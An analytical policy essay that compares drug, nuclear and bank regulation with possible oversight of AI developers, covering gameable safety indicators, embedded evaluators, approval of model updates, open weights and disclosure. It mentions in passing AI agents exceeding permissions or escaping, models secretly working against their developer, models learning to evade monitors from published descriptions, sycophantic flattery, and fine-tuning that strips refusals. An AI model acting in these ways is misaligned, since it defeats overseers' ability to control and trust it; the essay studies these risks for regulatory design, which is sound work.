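
| Indicator | How a developer could game it | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Times agents exceeded their permissions, per million sessions | Grant such broad permissions that agents rarely exceed them | Review the permissions and a sample of sessions |
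| Share of planted violations that monitors catch | Plant obvious ones | Write the violations and keep them secret |
| Time needed to stop every copy of a model | Warn staff before the drill, or leave out copies on rented computers | Choose the moment and compare computing records |
| Number of people who can copy model weights | Let several people share an account | Compare accounts with door and network logs |
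| Time between an agent's first unauthorised act and its discovery | Start the clock at the first alert | Reconstruct a few incidents from raw logs |
| Safety repairs past their deadline | Close a repair and reopen it under another name | Test whether "closed" repairs work |

The first two indicators are much more useful together. If a developer reports four violations but its monitors catch only 40 per cent of planted ones, the true number is probably closer to ten, assuming that real violations are about as easy to spot as planted ones. A developer that reports eight violations and catches 95 per cent of planted ones may have better safeguards.

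An indicator can also discourage good behaviour without anyone cheating. An operator whose reactor has already had three unplanned shutdowns has a reason to hesitate before a fourth. If a regulator counted how often an AI developer halted its agents, the developer's engineers would have the same reason to hesitate before halting them. A better indicator would be how quickly the developer can halt them.

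Indicators can also stop being informative. On average, 86 per cent fewer nuclear indicators fell outside the green range each year in 2015–2024 than in the previous 15 years. Safer plants explain part of the drop, but indicators that are nearly always green no longer separate good plants from mediocre ones. NRC staff began designing new indicators and gave up after the industry told them that the agency already had enough data. AI indicators would probably need replacing much sooner, because developers change their systems faster than utilities rebuild reactors.

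### Embedded evaluators and resident inspectors

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman each promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch training, talk to staff and study how the company builds and uses its models. NRC rules give resident inspectors almost the same access at nuclear plants. Inspectors get immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, and the plant's operator may not tell its staff that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks it to.

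The main difference is who controls the arrangement. The NRC chooses and employs its inspectors, and a plant owner cannot replace a difficult one. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profit groups that would use their own money.

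On 29 September the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The companies were still negotiating over who would control what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised publication "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control as late as 5 October. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets, and one proposal was to have their own employees observe the evaluators. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to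 remove confidential information.

OpenAI also dismissed three employees that autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak, which would make an evaluator's access to staff much less valuable. The NRC now rarely issues fines and reserves them for offences such as retaliation against workers who raise safety concerns.

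On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. They will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether demanding tests provoke it, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

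thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators receive only some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. That is a fair reading of the terms, although a narrow assignment has an advantage too. Davis-Besse's resident inspectors could go almost anywhere in the plant and still didn't recognise corrosion when they saw it, whereas Apollo's staff specialise in the behaviour they are looking for. Their disadvantage is time, because a four-month visit cannot reveal a problem that develops after they leave.

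Evaluators also have no equivalent of the action matrix. If Apollo finds that a monitor would miss sabotage by a model, it can tell OpenAI and eventually the public. OpenAI then decides whether to fix the monitor, and nobody is required to check again afterward.

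## Changes made after approval

Inspectors can check whether a product still matches what an agency approved. Often it doesn't, because drug companies move factories, reactor operators replace old equipment and AI developers retrain their models. Reviewing every change would delay repairs as well as risky alterations, so each regime has some way of deciding which changes need permission.

### Drugs on the market

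The FDA ranks manufacturing changes to a drug by how much they could harm the product. A company that wants to change a drug's inactive ingredients must generally wait for approval. If it moves production to another suitable factory, it usually gives 30 days' notice, during which the agency can object. The company reports minor changes, such as a new bottle size, once a year. It may add a stricter quality test as soon as it notifies the agency.

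The rules for labels also depend on the direction of the change. A company that learns of a new danger may strengthen its warning immediately and seek approval afterwards, but it must get approval before weakening a warning. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned a musician who lost her arm after a badly placed injection of an anti-nausea drug. The Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of the label did not protect the drug's maker from her lawsuit, because the company could have strengthened the warning on its own.

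Companies must report any serious and unexpected harm to a patient within 15 days of learning of it. Doctors and patients report voluntarily, so many cases never reach the agency, and nobody can calculate how common a side effect is from the reports alone. Reports work best for rare and distinctive injuries, such as the birth defects that thalidomide caused, and work badly when a drug causes more of something already common. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a clinical trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Individual reports could not have established this, because many of the patients were old enough to have heart attacks anyway. A system for reporting AI incidents would have the same weakness. It might reveal a model that helped someone build an unusual weapon, but not one that made ordinary fraud 10 per cent more common.

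The FDA also restricts the distribution of some dangerous drugs. It approved thalidomide in 1998 as a treatment for a painful complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors may prescribe it, and women who could become pregnant must take pregnancy tests and use contraception. An AI agency could similarly restrict a model with strong hacking abilities to vetted security teams, provided that the developer kept control of the weights.

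Withdrawing a drug is slow if the company resists. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on early evidence and required a further trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit. FDA staff proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the agency held a hearing in 2022 and withdrew approval in April 2023. The government can suspend approval at once if a drug is an imminent hazard, but it has used this power only once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. The AI Now Institute sees a "significant drop" in the FDA's ability to act once a drug is on sale, although doctors can still refuse to prescribe it and insurers can refuse to pay.

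### Follow-up studies that arrive late

The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company studies it further. Companies have a poor record of completing these studies. In one study that Carpenter and Ezell cite, they had fulfilled only 31 per cent of 85 commitments after five years. More recent figures are mixed. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* lists 1,636 legally required studies outstanding in September 2024, of which 30 per cent were behind their original schedule or had ended early. Just over half of those were studies in children.

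Open studies include many that companies have only recently agreed to start, so an older group gives a better idea of how they end. This is what had happened by September 2024 to the 316 studies that the FDA required in fiscal year 2018:

| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 112 | 35% |
| Delayed | 75 | 24% |
| FDA released the company from the duty | 64 | 20% |
| Submitted and awaiting the FDA's decision | 19 | 6% |
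| Under way or not yet due to start | 46 | 15% |

Companies did better with studies they had agreed to without any legal requirement, fulfilling 69 of the 100 voluntary commitments from the same year. The difference probably has more to do with the studies than with the value of legal duties, since many voluntary commitments are easier to complete. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* counted 331 voluntary commitments for drugs approved between 2009 and 2012, and only 33 were for new clinical trials.

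Companies have a better record with some groups of required studies. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* examined 17 FDA approvals that came with obligations for further clinical research. By December 2018, after a median of seven and a half years, companies had met all the obligations for 13 of the approvals, eight of them late. The researchers counted obligations as met on time if the FDA had released the company from them.

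A company has little reason to hurry a confirmatory trial once it can sell the drug. Patients may also be reluctant to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the agency approves a drug on early evidence, while the company still needs that approval.

Carpenter and Ezell identify another source of leverage. A drug company expects most of its future profit to come from new products, so it wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge them. This incentive should be stronger for an AI developer that releases several models a year, at least if each one required approval. An agency could refuse to consider the next model until the developer had completed the studies it promised for the last one. The agency should also require anything essential, such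 as a working system for detecting misuse, to be in place before release.

### Change plans for medical software

The FDA regulates some software as a medical device, and improving such software may require a new application. In December 2022 Congress authorised an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again.

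Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software every three months on images from newer scanners. Each new version would have to find at least 92 per cent of the strokes in 1,000 scans it had never processed, and raise false alarms on no more than 10 per cent of healthy scans. If a version failed, the company would keep the old one. The plan would not let the company extend the software to tumours, because that would be a different medical use.

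The main advantage of such a plan is that the company commits to a test before seeing the result. An AI developer could do the same by agreeing, for instance, that a retrained model must refuse at least as many dangerous requests as the approved version did. But the FDA accepts a plan because it knows what the device is for. A general-purpose model has no defined set of uses, so neither the developer nor the regulator could be sure that the tests covered the abilities a change might affect.

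In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific release test for flattery. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. A change plan based on the existing tests would have allowed the update. A better plan would also have let expert testers stop a release because of problems that the tests didn't measure.

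A developer that used the same test for every update would also gradually select versions that happened to do well on it. An agency could prevent this by keeping its own supply of questions and using new ones each time.

### Reactor changes without an amendment

A nuclear operator modifies its plant constantly, and section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations governs which changes it can make on its own. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, applies to changes to the plant or procedures described in the operator's safety analysis, and to tests that the analysis doesn't describe. The operator can go ahead without a licence amendment if the change doesn't affect the technical specifications in its licence and meets none of eight criteria.

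Under four of the criteria, the operator needs an amendment if the change would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of an accident it has already analysed, or the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in important equipment. Two more apply if the change could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The last two apply if the change would alter a basic design limit for the barriers around the radioactive material, or depart from the method of calculation in the safety analysis. The operator records its reasoning for the changes it evaluates this way and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) explains to inspectors which changes need this written record and which need prior approval.

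The phrase "more than minimally" dates from 1999. The earlier rule, described in Federal Register (1999), required approval if a change raised an "unreviewed safety question", which could mean any increase in risk, however small. Many operators had applied the rule loosely, but in the mid-1990s the NRC discovered that the Millstone plant in Connecticut had long departed from its own safety documents. Stricter enforcement then made the literal wording impractical, so the NRC replaced it.

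Small increases can still add up. Under industry guidance that the NRC endorsed, an increase in the radiation dose from an accident counts as minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the remaining margin below the regulatory limit. After ten changes that each used a full tenth, a plant would have 35 per cent of its original margin left (0.9^10), although no single change had needed approval. An AI agency could limit this drift by having developers compare each new version with the one it originally approved, as well as with the version before it.

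Operators can also misjudge their own changes. The San Onofre plant in California replaced its steam generators in 2010 and 2011 with units that had several hundred more tubes and different internal supports. Its owner, Southern California Edison, concluded that the new design did not need full NRC approval before installation. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and inspectors found heavy wear in thousands of others. The manufacturer's computer model had badly underestimated how fast steam would flow past the tubes. The plant never reopened. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had missed opportunities to question the owner's evaluation.

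AI developers would have even more trouble with such a test. An engineer can usually work out which systems a new pump affects, but nobody can reliably predict how retraining will alter a model's behaviour. If a developer had to show that retraining could not create a new kind of failure, it would need approval almost every time it retrained a model. A looser standard would depend on the developer's own tests, so the people making the change would also judge its importance, as happened at San Onofre.

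The NRC also faces limits on the changes it can impose. Mainly because of its "backfit" rule, it must usually justify the cost of a new requirement for an existing plant. After Fukushima, NRC staff wanted to require filters on the emergency vents of some older reactors, so that operators could relieve pressure while releasing less radioactive material. The estimated safety benefit did not cover the cost. Staff thought other considerations favoured the filters, but the commissioners dropped the idea in 2015.

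The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* reports that President Trump's May 2025 order, reflecting the same concern for stability, directed the NRC to set stringent thresholds for design changes during plant construction. The NRC covered such changes in its proposed rules of July 2026, which Power Magazine says combine 17 measures.

A backfit rule makes sense for an owner who has spent billions of dollars on a plant and would need months to install new equipment. It would be much harder to justify for a model on its developer's servers, where a new safeguard may take hours to install. An AI agency would also have difficulty satisfying the rule, since it cannot yet estimate how much a safeguard reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

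### New products at banks

Banks can introduce most new products without prior approval. Supervisors expect a bank to study the risks first, and they may criticise the product later. This flexibility helped risky mortgages spread before the 2008 crisis. Some of these mortgages let borrowers pay less than the monthly interest, so the amount they owed grew. US federal agencies did not issue joint guidance on these loans until late 2006, when house prices in much of the country had stopped rising.

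Bank supervisors sometimes require banks to get approval before making particular changes. A newly opened national bank must usually get the OCC's consent before departing significantly from its business plan in the first three years. From November 2021, the OCC also required national banks to get its written agreement before starting cryptocurrency business. It dropped that requirement in March 2025, although the statute had not changed. An AI supervisor could also use temporary approval requirements, for example for a developer's first agents with access to bank accounts, and remove them once it understood the risks. The cryptocurrency case also suggests that such requirements may disappear when an agency gets new leaders.

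### Five changes to one model

Suppose a developer releases a model in January and five things happen to it by summer. The table applies each regime's approach to them as literally as possible.

| Change | Drug approval | Device change plan | Reactor test | Bank supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer fine-tunes the model on recent conversations | New approval, as for a changed formula | Allowed if the plan covers it and the model passes the agreed tests | Approval, unless the developer can rule out new kinds of failure | No permission, but examiners may study the tests |
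| The developer lets the model operate customers' computers | New approval, as for a new use | New application, unless the plan includes this tool | Approval, because new kinds of accident are possible | No permission, but examiners may question the controls |
| The developer allows ten times more computation per answer | New approval, as for a higher dose | Allowed up to the highest setting in the plan | Licence amendment, as for raising a reactor's power | No permission, and examiners may not notice |
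| The developer loosens a filter on biology questions | New approval, as for a weaker warning | Allowed within limits set by the plan | Approval if the risk rises more than minimally | No permission, but examiners may object |
| A stranger removes the refusals from published weights and shares the result | The stranger needs approval | The plan does not cover the stranger | The stranger needs a licence | The stranger is outside supervision |

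The drug regime is too strict about fine-tuning if the developer does it every week. But fine-tuning can easily make a model less safe. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's customer interface to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and the resulting model complied with many requests that the original refused. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the model's refusals somewhat. A change plan seems the best fit. It would require the developer to test refusals again after every round of fine-tuning, and would make the developer responsible for fine-tuning that customers do on its servers.

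New tools are harder to oversee because a customer can often add them without telling the developer. The closest medical equivalent is a doctor prescribing an approved drug for an unapproved use, which American law generally allows. The FDA relies on the doctor's training and the threat of lawsuits to discourage reckless prescribing, but a customer needs no such training to connect a model to a browser. The developer could limit what its own service permits, for instance by blocking payments above a certain amount. A separate rule would have to cover customers who run the model elsewhere.

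The third change, an increase in the computation used per answer, is easier to handle in advance. A reactor's licence states its maximum power, and an agency could likewise approve a model up to a stated amount of computation per answer. The developer would have to test the model at that maximum. If it released the model at a tenth of the maximum, it could later raise the limit as far as the maximum without another review. But computation by parallel copies would have to count towards the maximum, or a customer could exceed it by dividing one task among a hundred copies.

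For the fourth change, an AI agency should adopt the drug rule that lets a company strengthen a warning before getting approval, because developers need to block a newly discovered jailbreak within hours. Nuclear law has a broader exception that lets operators depart from their licence in an emergency if they must act immediately to protect the public. Loosening a filter is rarely urgent, so the developer could wait for permission or follow a test agreed in advance. The agency would still have to review stronger safeguards afterwards, because a filter that blocks attackers may also stop a hospital from investigating an attack.

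Changing a model's instructions can affect its behavior as much as retraining it. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok produced posts praising Hitler after a software update altered its instructions. The company said the underlying model was not the cause. Any regime that required approval only for new weights would not have covered this change.

### Open weights and the European rule

None of the four regimes has an effective remedy for the fifth change once the weights are public. Someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result anonymously is unlikely to apply for approval or a licence. Even if the agency found and punished that person, others would still have their copies.

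Publishing a model's weights benefits researchers, who can study it without the developer's permission. It also lets a hospital keep using a version it has tested, knowing that nobody will change it. For the hospital, this makes an open model more like a drug than a model accessed through a company's interface would be. The risk comes from what other people can do with the published weights.

An agency could require the developer to test the most dangerous version that others could plausibly make. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the result still fell below its own "High" danger level. Such a test is much more informative than asking the original model harmful questions, but people may later find better ways to modify the model, when nobody can recall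 the weights. Developers can also try to make models harder to modify, although Carpenter and Ezell consider it an open question how well these methods will work.

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat all the provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's life, which begins with the main pre-training run. The provider therefore cannot escape its duties by renaming an update, and the Commission does not have to decide when an update becomes a new model. If a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, the provider must keep assessing and reducing the risks throughout that life, but these rules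 do not require it to get permission for an update. The EU also has a rule for when someone else who modifies a model takes on the provider's duties.

Someone else who modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10^26 operations, the cutoff would be 10^26. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original total instead uses a third of the Act's threshold for models with systemic risk. That cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly one-thirtieth of the cutoff in this example.

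The test would detect large projects but almost never an outsider who fine-tunes a model to stop it refusing requests. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (weight) for each token of text. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on ten million tokens would take about 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the 10^26 in the example. On a literal reading, three companies could also modify a model in turn, each adding 30 per cent to the training compute, without any of them becoming a provider.

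The European Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and says the rule is mainly meant for future ones. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. However, the guidelines are not legally binding, and the one-third figure is only an indication of significant change. A court could therefore find that a much smaller modification had changed a model's risk enough to make the modifier a provider.

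The original provider still has duties when a modification falls below the threshold. The guidelines make those who modify a model heavily responsible for their changes, partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the resulting risks. That reasoning implies that the original provider should consider foreseeable smaller changes, such as the removal of refusals, in its own risk assessment. Publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk doesn't exempt the provider from this duty. The provider also can't avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards, which is sensible because others may remove them.

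### A year of monthly updates

A simple calculation shows why an agency's treatment of updates matters. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 5 per cent are dangerous. The agency's tests catch 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, so it rejects 45 and misses five. Of the 955 models it approves, about 0.5 per cent are dangerous.

Now suppose each safe model receives an update every month, and each update has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a danger. The chance that none of a model's 12 updates introduces one is 0.99^12, or about 89 per cent. By the end of the year, the model has about an 11 per cent chance of having become dangerous, more than 20 times the risk left after the original review.

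All of these figures are invented, and the example assumes that:

- every model is either safe or dangerous, and the tests never reject a safe one;
- rejected models stay off the market;
- nobody tests the updates;
- each update carries the same risk, whatever happened in earlier months;
- nobody finds and removes a danger during the year.

Changing these assumptions can change the result a lot. If developers made superficial changes to the 45 rejected models and resubmitted them once, four or five more might pass the same tests, nearly doubling the number of dangerous models released. If the update risk came entirely from one developer in a hundred that always shipped a dangerous first update, the yearly figure would be 1 per cent.

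Testing each update with the same 90 per cent success rate would reduce the monthly risk to 0.1 per cent and the yearly risk to about 1.2 per cent. Finding problems quickly also helps. If the developer removed every danger one month after introducing it, only about 1 per cent of models would be dangerous at any time, although the same 11 per cent would have been dangerous at some point in the year. A month may be far too long if a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon.

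With these figures, an agency would reduce risk much more by testing updates than by improving its first review. Raising the first test's success rate from 90 to 99 per cent would cut the share of dangerous models at release by less than half a percentage point. Catching half of the dangerous updates would lower the yearly risk from 11 per cent to about 6. The first review would be the larger source of risk only if fewer than about one update in 2,300 introduced a danger.

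## Public records and confidential supervision

An agency that tested every update to an AI model would soon hold thousands of results and would need rules about who else could read them. American regulators publish a great deal about individual drugs and reactors, but very little of their assessments of individual banks.

### What outsiders can read

When the FDA approves a new drug, it posts the label and its staff's scientific reviews, with trade secrets removed. Before deciding, it may ask a committee of outside experts for advice at a public meeting. In November 2020, one committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Asked whether the company's favourable trial was good evidence that the drug worked, ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway the following June, and three committee members resigned. Outsiders could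 follow the dispute because the vote and the criticisms of the FDA's own statistician were public.

In the past, the FDA usually released a refusal letter only if it later approved the drug, so until then the company decided how to describe the refusal. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases covered only 14 per cent of the statements in the letters, and companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters.

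In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters in a public database. All concerned drugs it had since approved, and most were already public elsewhere (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). In September it made a bigger change, releasing 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promising to publish new ones promptly. *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, warns companies that investors can now compare their statements with the FDA's reasons. The policy may not last, since RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected* quotes a lawyer who thinks it may violate the agency's own disclosure regulations. The software vendor IntuitionLabs' guide, *FDA Complete Response Letters Dataset*, reports that the FDA paused the policy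 at one point.

The NRC's online library contains licence applications, letters between the agency and plant owners, and inspection reports. People who live near a plant can ask for a hearing on its licence if they have a specific, supported objection. The agency withholds security details, such as how guards would respond to an attack.

A regulator that withholds records for security reasons can end up withholding safety information too. In 2004 the NRC began withholding nearly all its documents on a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes fuel for the US Navy. In March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked there and could have started a chain reaction, which might have killed a worker. Local people learned of the leak a year later from the NRC's annual report to Congress, and the agency then released many of the documents.

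Banks publish financial reports every quarter, and the agencies must publish final enforcement orders. The FDIC also publishes the number of "problem banks" and their combined assets, but not their names. Ratings, examination reports and supervisors' letters are confidential supervisory information. A bank generally needs the agency's permission to show them to outsiders, and the OCC's current rule suggests that unauthorised disclosure may be a crime.

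In the summer of 2026, the OCC and FDIC proposed looser rules for disclosing confidential supervisory information. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains that banks could share this information with affiliates, contractors and possible merger partners without asking permission each time, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The OCC would also remove the reference to criminal penalties. The public would gain much less, since the agencies would release examination papers only after 25 years.

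### Bank runs and candour

The OCC (2026) proposal still gives two reasons for keeping supervision confidential. Disclosure could frighten away a bank's customers and perhaps start a run, and it could make bankers and examiners less frank.

Even a solvent bank can suffer a run. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and holds loans that will eventually repay $105 million but would sell for only $80 million today. The bank can pay everyone if they wait, but if they all demand their money now, it will run out after paying $80 million, so each depositor has a reason to withdraw before the others. A published bad rating could lead them all to withdraw on the same day. Deposit insurance removes this reason for most households, but not for a company with millions in one account.

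Some evidence suggests that publication is less dangerous than the example implies. In *Do Depositors Care About Enforcement Actions?* (2001), Alton Gilbert and Mark Vaughan studied banks whose enforcement orders the Federal Reserve made public in the 1990s and found no unusual loss of deposits. However, money moved more slowly then than in the run on Silicon Valley Bank, where many depositors also knew each other.

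The argument about candour is harder to test. The NRC has published inspection reports for decades and still learns a lot about plants, but its inspectors have a legal right to enter and inspect them. Bank examiners also have strong legal access to documents, but if their criticisms became public, they might lose the informal conversations in which a risk manager admits that a control doesn't work. Banks might also spend their time disputing the wording of the criticisms, much as nuclear operators dispute the colour rating of a finding.

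### What the published stress tests did

The closest thing to an experiment in publishing supervisors' findings was the 2009 test of the 19 largest American banking companies, which the Treasury announced in February. Supervisors estimated whether each company had enough capital to survive a worse-than-expected recession and keep lending. In May they published the results for each company, which showed that ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total.

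Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, examined how the banks' share prices moved around the announcements. Investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. After allowing for investors' expectations, the study found that banks with larger shortfalls had worse returns. Morgan suggested on Liberty Street Economics that the new information may have helped calm the panic.

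Later research is less consistent. The literature summary in *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance* lists three studies in which American test results significantly affected bank shares or the cost of insuring against a bank's default, and one that found no significant effect on the day of release. Findings on European tests are also mixed. Share prices are an imperfect measure because the average may not move if good news about some banks offsets bad news about others.

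Before the 2009 results came out, the Treasury had also promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise themselves, so a bad result did not mean that a bank would fail. In July 2010, Ireland's two largest banks passed a published European test, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue. Publication seems most likely to calm people when they believe the results and someone can fix the weaknesses. The studies concern standard estimates of capital at large banks, so they don't show what would happen if supervisors published an examiner's opinion that a small bank's managers were incompetent.

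Banks had long complained that they could not see the models the Federal Reserve used to calculate their losses in stress tests. Hintze (2026) traces the agency's change of policy to a 2024 lawsuit. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports that its governors voted 6–1 in October 2025 to seek comments on publishing the models, and that critics replied that banks could game them. A bank that knew the model underestimated losses on one kind of loan could make more of those loans. Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has kept its existing stress-based capital requirements until 2027 while it revises the tests.

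### What secrecy costs

Depositors and investors could not see Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open supervisory findings before it failed. The bank's published accounts did disclose the fall in the value of its bonds, but the findings would have shown that its managers were handling the danger badly. If examiners had published the first liquidity findings in 2021, customers could have responded gradually while the bank was still healthy, whereas publishing them in early March 2023 might only have started the run a few days sooner.

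Secrecy also keeps outsiders from comparing supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues could show that state examiners were more lenient than federal ones only because they had access to confidential ratings. An outside economist can't check whether examiners in Dallas would have accepted what examiners in San Francisco accepted, or whether the recent cuts in supervision have caused examiners to miss more problems. The Federal Reserve publishes the total number of outstanding findings and the share of large banks with satisfactory ratings, but outsiders can't identify an individual examiner's mistake from these figures.

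The OCC's proposal might help a little. It would let a non-profit group or trade association collect confidential information from several banks for up to three months and combine it anonymously. A trade association could then show that examiners treat similar banks differently, but it would have less reason to show that examiners are too lenient.

### What an AI regulator might withhold

An AI test report may contain instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, a working method of breaking into a hospital, or a jailbreak that still works. Publishing these would help attackers. Publishing a description of a developer's monitoring system also creates a problem that banks don't have. The description may end up in a later model's training data, and that model could then learn how to avoid the monitor.

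Trade secrets are also a stronger reason for confidentiality in AI than in drugs. A patent usually protects a new medicine even after the FDA publishes its review, whereas an AI developer often relies on keeping a training method secret. But developers can misuse this argument to hide embarrassing results, such as a model's failure rate in a safety test, which is rarely a trade secret even if the training method is.

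The regulator's computers would attract spies. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had been reading its staff's emails for well over a year. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the three banking agencies have since agreed to limit how much highly sensitive material they send and store, partly by reviewing it at the bank. They also promised to tell a bank within 72 hours if someone compromises its supervisory information. American Banker's *Regulators answered half of banks’ data-security asks* quotes law professor Julie Andersen Hill, who points out that banks cannot sue to enforce the promise.

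AI examiners could likewise read the most dangerous files on the developer's premises without taking copies. But they would then have nothing to compare against if the developer later altered a file. They could keep only a short code calculated from each file, which would reveal any alteration without revealing the contents.

One reason to publish is that outside scientists may notice what regulators and developers missed, such as a test that allowed too little time or used a different model from the one customers received. Other developers can learn from a failure, as Three Mile Island's operators might have learned from the earlier mistake in Ohio. OpenAI published an account of July's attack on Hugging Face, so any developer can check whether its own supposedly isolated agents could communicate in the same way. Publication can also increase public trust, but that depends on what it reveals,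 and people who read that a quarter of a developer's safeguards failed may reasonably trust the developer less.

### Could an AI developer suffer a run?

AI developers do not face anything quite like a bank run. A customer loses little by being the last to cancel a subscription, because the model does not run out as a bank's cash does. If half the customers left, the developer would lose revenue, but the rest could still use the service.

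Investors and lenders could leave more suddenly. A developer that needs new funding every year to pay for its data centres might run out of money after a frightening report and dismiss the staff who guard its model weights. Regulators would need a plan for securing a failing developer's models. However, any indebted company can face similar trouble, and stock-market rules still usually require public companies to disclose bad news that matters to investors.

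The closest parallel to a bank run is a race between attackers and the people repairing a weakness. If a regulator announced on Monday that a particular phrase defeated a model's safeguards, thousands of people could try it before the developer fixed the weakness on Wednesday. Publication would cause the harm, as it can with a bank. But the danger mostly ends once the weakness is repaired, which justifies delaying publication for days or months rather than 25 years. Security researchers already work this way. Google's Project Zero, for instance, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An openly published model would need different treatment because many of its copies will never receive the repair.

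### Publication, private reports and classified tests

Developers publish safety frameworks and "system cards", which describe a model's tests and known risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around publishing frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the laws already passed. Under New York's law, a developer can meet its duty to publish a transparency report by including the required information in a system card. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must justify the omissions and keep records.

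Incident reports are much less open. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that New York exempts them from its public-records law. California does the same, but from 2027 its emergency office must publish an annual summary with the names removed. This compromise is sensible but may be hard to carry out. Removing names hides a bank's identity when there are thousands of banks, but if only five companies train the largest models, a reader could probably guess which one reported that 1,000 agents had escaped.

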